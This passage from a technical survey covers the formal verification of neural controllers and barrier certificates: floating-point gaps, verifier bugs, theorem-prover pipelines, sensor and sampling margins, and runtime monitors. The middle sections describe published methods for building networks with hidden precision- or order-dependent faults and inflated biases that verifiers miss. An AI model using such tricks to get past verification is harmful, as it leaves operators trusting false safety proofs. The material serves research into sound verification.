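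The barrier can be rounded safely because the solver checks the rounded version and the barrier never runs on the system. Rounding the controller, however, makes the verified closed loop differ from the deployed one. Suppose training produced the controller −1.96·tanh(x) and the formula contains −2·tanh(x). The solver verifies the barrier x² − 3.64 for the rounded controller, but at the edge of its region, x ≈ 1.908, the deployed system moves outwards at a rate of about 0.03. The barrier x² − 1 is still valid for the deployed system, since rounding changes the controller's output at x = 1 by only 0.03 and the margin there is 0.52.

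The simplest remedy is to deploy the rounded controller, which may perform slightly worse than the trained one. The alternative is to bound the difference between the two controllers and include it in D.

### Floating-point arithmetic

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Verifiers that use real arithmetic model neither effect.

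Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to attack image classifiers. They darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its class. They then searched for a permitted change that brought the network close to misclassifying the image, and added tiny random perturbations until rounding error changed the predicted class. They tested 64 images on five PyTorch implementations of the same network, and the attack refuted the verifier's claim in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 involved a fast convolution algorithm with a large rounding error.

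These failures occurred where the verified property barely held. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether a more conservative verifier avoids them. The verifier is a formally verified program that uses exact arithmetic to bound a classifier's sensitivity with a Lipschitz constant. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only for image changes of length 2·10⁻⁶ or less. The search found none at the sizes people normally verify.

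That changed when he added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in real arithmetic, so the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and the network's accuracy stayed above 98 percent. But the large numbers increased the rounding errors about a millionfold, and the search refuted 24 of the certificates. The same manipulation led to 204 and 370 refuted certificates on two other networks.

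A controller can fail in the same way. Suppose the running controller computes (10⁸ − 2·tanh(x)) − 10⁸. In real arithmetic this equals −2·tanh(x), so every proof about the original controller applies. But near 10⁸, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the expression in parentheses rounds to 10⁸ and the output is always 0, which leaves the plant uncontrolled and unsafe.

Faults in a network are harder to catch when they depend on where the network runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with such faults. They hid a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and used its output to switch the network to wrong answers. Other hidden neurons reacted to the order of summation. One such network, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11 percent of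 test images correctly when it received them in batches of ten, and 0.11 percent when it received them one at a time. All eight verifiers in the study missed the fault that depended on precision and the hardest of the faults that depended on order.

The danger is much smaller for an honestly trained controller. The rounding error of −2·tanh(x) in 32-bit arithmetic is around 10⁻⁷, millions of times smaller than the margin of x² − 1. Rounding can still matter when a certificate's margin is thin. The docking certificate of Mandal and colleagues has to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, about the spacing between 32-bit numbers just above 1, so rounding in the controller could cancel the fall.

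### Proofs that account for rounding

Exact rational arithmetic removes rounding from the verifier, but Jia and Rinard doubt that it would be fast enough for whole networks. The result would also hold only if the deployed network computed exactly, and they knew of no deep learning library that supported this.

A verifier can instead bound the rounding errors of the deployed network. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. They offer no verifier that is sound when the order is unknown, and suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. A controller that runs on one embedded processor with a fixed order of operations is easier to verify this way than a classifier on a graphics processor, but the proof then applies only to that build of the software.

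Murray's method keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and adds a separate bound on how far the floating-point output can drift from the real one. The check takes milliseconds per input. It rejects every certificate that his search had refuted, and few valid ones except on one of the image tasks. A barrier proof could treat the drift as a disturbance, provided that the bound covered every state on the zero-level set. Murray proved his theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the check itself runs in unverified Python. The theory requires activations that floating point computes exactly, so it covers ReLU but not tanh.

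Quantisation, which Jia and Rinard also discuss, removes the drift. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/64, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/4096. As long as the accumulated rounding error stays below 1/8192, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/4096 recovers the exact sum. Quantisation makes training harder, because the network has to work well with such coarse values.

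The most direct approach is to verify the program code itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11 percent of the programs and a wrong answer for 3 percent. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

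In one of their examples, the activation x/(1 + |x|) never decreases in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it drops slightly when x rises from 15 to 15.0000029, because the sum in the denominator rounds up. A proof that needs a monotone controller, such as the two-corner check for order-preserving systems, would not strictly apply to this code.

### Bugs in verifiers

Edwards and colleagues rely on the soundness of SMT solvers, but a program that implements a sound algorithm can still contain errors. In the 2023 neural network verification competition, Marabou reported every instance of one benchmark as proved, but this result was unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

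A verifier's errors are hard to spot when nobody knows the right answer. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The training also made the networks robust to the usual gradient attacks, so a verifier cannot find the counterexamples by a quick search and has to attempt a proof. The benchmark exposed bugs in the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* included a version of it. Because the networks are classifiers, the benchmark does not test the code that bounds ∇B or a plant's dynamics. The literature covered here contains no comparable test for barrier verifiers.

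A stronger safeguard is a proof object, a record that a small separate program can check. For the closed loop x⁺ = 0.9x with B = |x| − 1, a violation on the piece from x = 0 to x = 1 would need x ≤ 1 and 0.9x > 1. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.9 gives 0.9x ≤ 0.9, which contradicts the second. The multiplier 0.9 is the proof object for this piece. A solver may take a long time to find such multipliers in a large problem, but the checker only multiplies and adds.

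For a ReLU network, the proof record must contain a set of multipliers for each case the solver split off, so it grows with the number of cases. Zhou and colleagues write that existing proof-producing verifiers are each tied to one base verifier. For an SOS proof, the multipliers and Gram matrices can serve as the record, once the solver's numerical error is accounted for. Checking the record ensures that a bug in the search has not produced a false proof, but this guarantee still depends on giving the checker the right network and barrier conditions.

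### Theorem provers

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, also called interactive theorem provers, check proofs with a small program called the kernel. Several provers can reason about differential equations, but they cannot handle large neural networks. The usual solution is to split the proof, so that the prover handles the plant and a network verifier handles the controller.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed VerSAILLE using differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations, and its prover KeYmaera X. According to *Vancomycert*, the method starts from a control envelope that KeYmaera X has proved safe. The envelope is a rule for which inputs are allowed in each state. VerSAILLE turns it into a specification for the network, and any network that meets the specification inherits the envelope's safety for all time. The benchmark was airborne collision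 avoidance.

The control envelope for the running example, ẋ = x + u, requires u < −1 at x = 1 and u > 1 at x = −1. The prover shows that any continuous controller meeting these two conditions keeps the state between −1 and 1, so the network only has to be checked at those two points. The network u = −2·tanh(x) passes, with outputs of about −1.52 and 1.52. With more state variables, the specification has to hold along the whole zero-level set of the barrier certificate rather than at two points.

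Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, object that Teuber and colleagues joined the two halves by hand. Their tool, Vehicle, lets the user write the network's specification once. It then translates the specification into a training loss, queries for Marabou, and definitions for the provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

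One example is a car in a crosswind. In each step the wind changes by at most 1 and the sensor misreads the car's position by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s′ and the previous one s, and returns a change in velocity. The network's specification is that, for readings up to 3.25 in magnitude, the output differs from s − 2s′ by less than 1.25.

The position after the next step equals twice the current position, minus the previous position, plus the network's output, plus the change in wind. Substituting the specification cancels both positions and leaves the errors: 2 · 0.25 from the current reading, 0.25 from the previous one, 1.25 from the network and 1 from the wind. They add up to 3, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre. Its next reading is then less than 3.25 units from the centre, where the specification applies again. By induction, the car stays within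 3 units at every step, despite sensor error and wind.

The other example is a device that gives doses of an antibiotic at fixed intervals, while the drug concentration in the blood changes continuously. The network's specification is that the current concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose stays within a safe limit. The Rocq proof, about 1,200 lines long, shows that meeting this specification prevents an overdose at all times if doses are far enough apart that each peaks before the next.

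No prover's kernel checks either proof from end to end. Marabou's result enters Rocq and Imandra as an axiom and Isabelle as an assumption, so the user must trust both Marabou and Vehicle. The Agda version also replaces real numbers with fractions, which is sound only for networks without functions such as tanh. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle stores a hash of the network file to detect whether someone later swaps the network.

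Daggitt and colleagues criticise learned barrier certificates because the central part of the safety argument is "entirely sub-symbolic, and itself unverified", meaning that the certificate consists of weights with no readable structure. This objection is right for a candidate that has passed only tests at sampled states, but not for one that a sound verifier has accepted, because training only proposes the candidate and the verifier's check proves it. Vehicle's own networks also have unreadable weights and become usable once Marabou has checked them.

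The objection has some force regarding reliance on the solver. In Vehicle's examples, a person can read the invariant and a kernel checks the reasoning about the plant. With a neural barrier, the derivative condition also depends on an automatic tool, often one that produces no proof object. But nobody has to invent the invariant, which is the hard step when a system has no simple formula like the car's. Daggitt and colleagues suggest that Vehicle and theorem provers could help verify learned certificates.

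### Plants, sensors and sampling

No theorem prover can establish that the equations describe the real plant. Engineers estimate the disturbance bound D from measurements, and the proof depends on that estimate. In the running example, the margin of x² − 1 means that the certificate would still hold if the plant's growth rate were 1.5 instead of 1, or if the actuator delivered a third less than the controller commands.

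When a sensor measurement is off by e, the controller computes u = −2·tanh(x + e). At x = 1, the state moves inwards as long as 2·tanh(1 + e) exceeds 1, which holds for every e above −0.45. To prove this in general, a verifier needs one extra variable for each measured quantity. For a similar reason, Yang and colleagues doubled the number of state variables when they certified controllers with a state estimator.

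A sampled controller acts on its last measurement until the next one, so the bound on sensor error also gives a safe sampling period h. Inside the region |x| ≤ 1, the state's speed is at most 1 + 2·tanh(1) ≈ 2.52. With h = 0.17, the state moves less than 0.43 between readings, which is within the tolerance of 0.45, so it cannot leave the region.

This argument is cautious, since the exact formula for one sampling step shows that the region stays invariant for periods up to about 1.46, more than eight times the limit the argument gives. Checking the sampled system directly gives the better answer, but it requires either an exact solution of the plant's equations over one step, which linear plants have, or a bound on the error of an approximate solution. The check also has to cover the states between readings.

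The same calculations for x² − 3.64 show how little a thin certificate says about a real system, although both proofs are equally correct for the formula:

| Error | Tolerated by x² − 1 | Tolerated by x² − 3.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Push on the state | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Sensor error | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Loss of actuator strength | 34% | 0.3% |
| Sampling period (cautious bound) | 0.17 | 0.008 |

Each entry assumes that the other errors are zero, but errors that occur together share one margin. With a push of up to 0.2 and a sensor error of up to 0.2, the controller's reading must be at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when the state is at 1, which leaves about 0.11 for movement between readings after the sensor error. The state can then move at a speed of up to 2.87, so the cautious bound on the sampling period falls from 0.17 to 0.037.

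### Checking the certificate at run time

If the margins are uncertain or a full proof is out of reach, a monitor can check the certificate while the system runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes such a monitor for neural barriers. At each observation, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach in the near future. A verifier then checks the barrier conditions only on that region. If the check fails, the monitor raises an alarm and a fail-safe controller can take over.

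The monitor must look far enough ahead to allow for the time each check takes. If it observes the system every ε time units and the fail-safe needs h time units of warning, each check must look 2ε + h ahead and finish within ε. For example, if a vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop and its monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. Under these conditions, Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive verdict means the barrier conditions hold along the trajectory for the next h time units.

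Runtime monitoring is attractive because the system visits only a small part of its state space. A grid along a single trajectory needs about 100 points, while a comparable grid over six state variables needs 10¹². A real monitor needs a number in between, because it has to cover all the states that the system might reach. Henzinger and colleagues applied their monitor to a satellite rendezvous with a ReLU barrier and reported that it detected violations with little overhead.

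A monitor gives a weaker guarantee than a proof in advance because it covers only the current horizon. Safety after that depends on a fail-safe that works from every state in which an alarm can occur, and the fail-safe needs its own proof. The monitor also needs a sound bound on how the plant can move. Over two seconds, a rough bound may be enough, and it is easier to justify than a model that is accurate for all time.

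Run-time checks are themselves floating-point programs. A safety filter adjusts the controller's input at each step so that the barrier inequality holds, but *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that an input can satisfy the inequality as computed and still violate it in exact arithmetic, especially near the actuator's limits. To prevent this, a fast floating-point algorithm proposes an input, and the filter accepts it only if a separate check establishes the barrier inequality and the actuator bounds without relying on that algorithm's numerical decisions. Counterexample loops divide the work in the same way.
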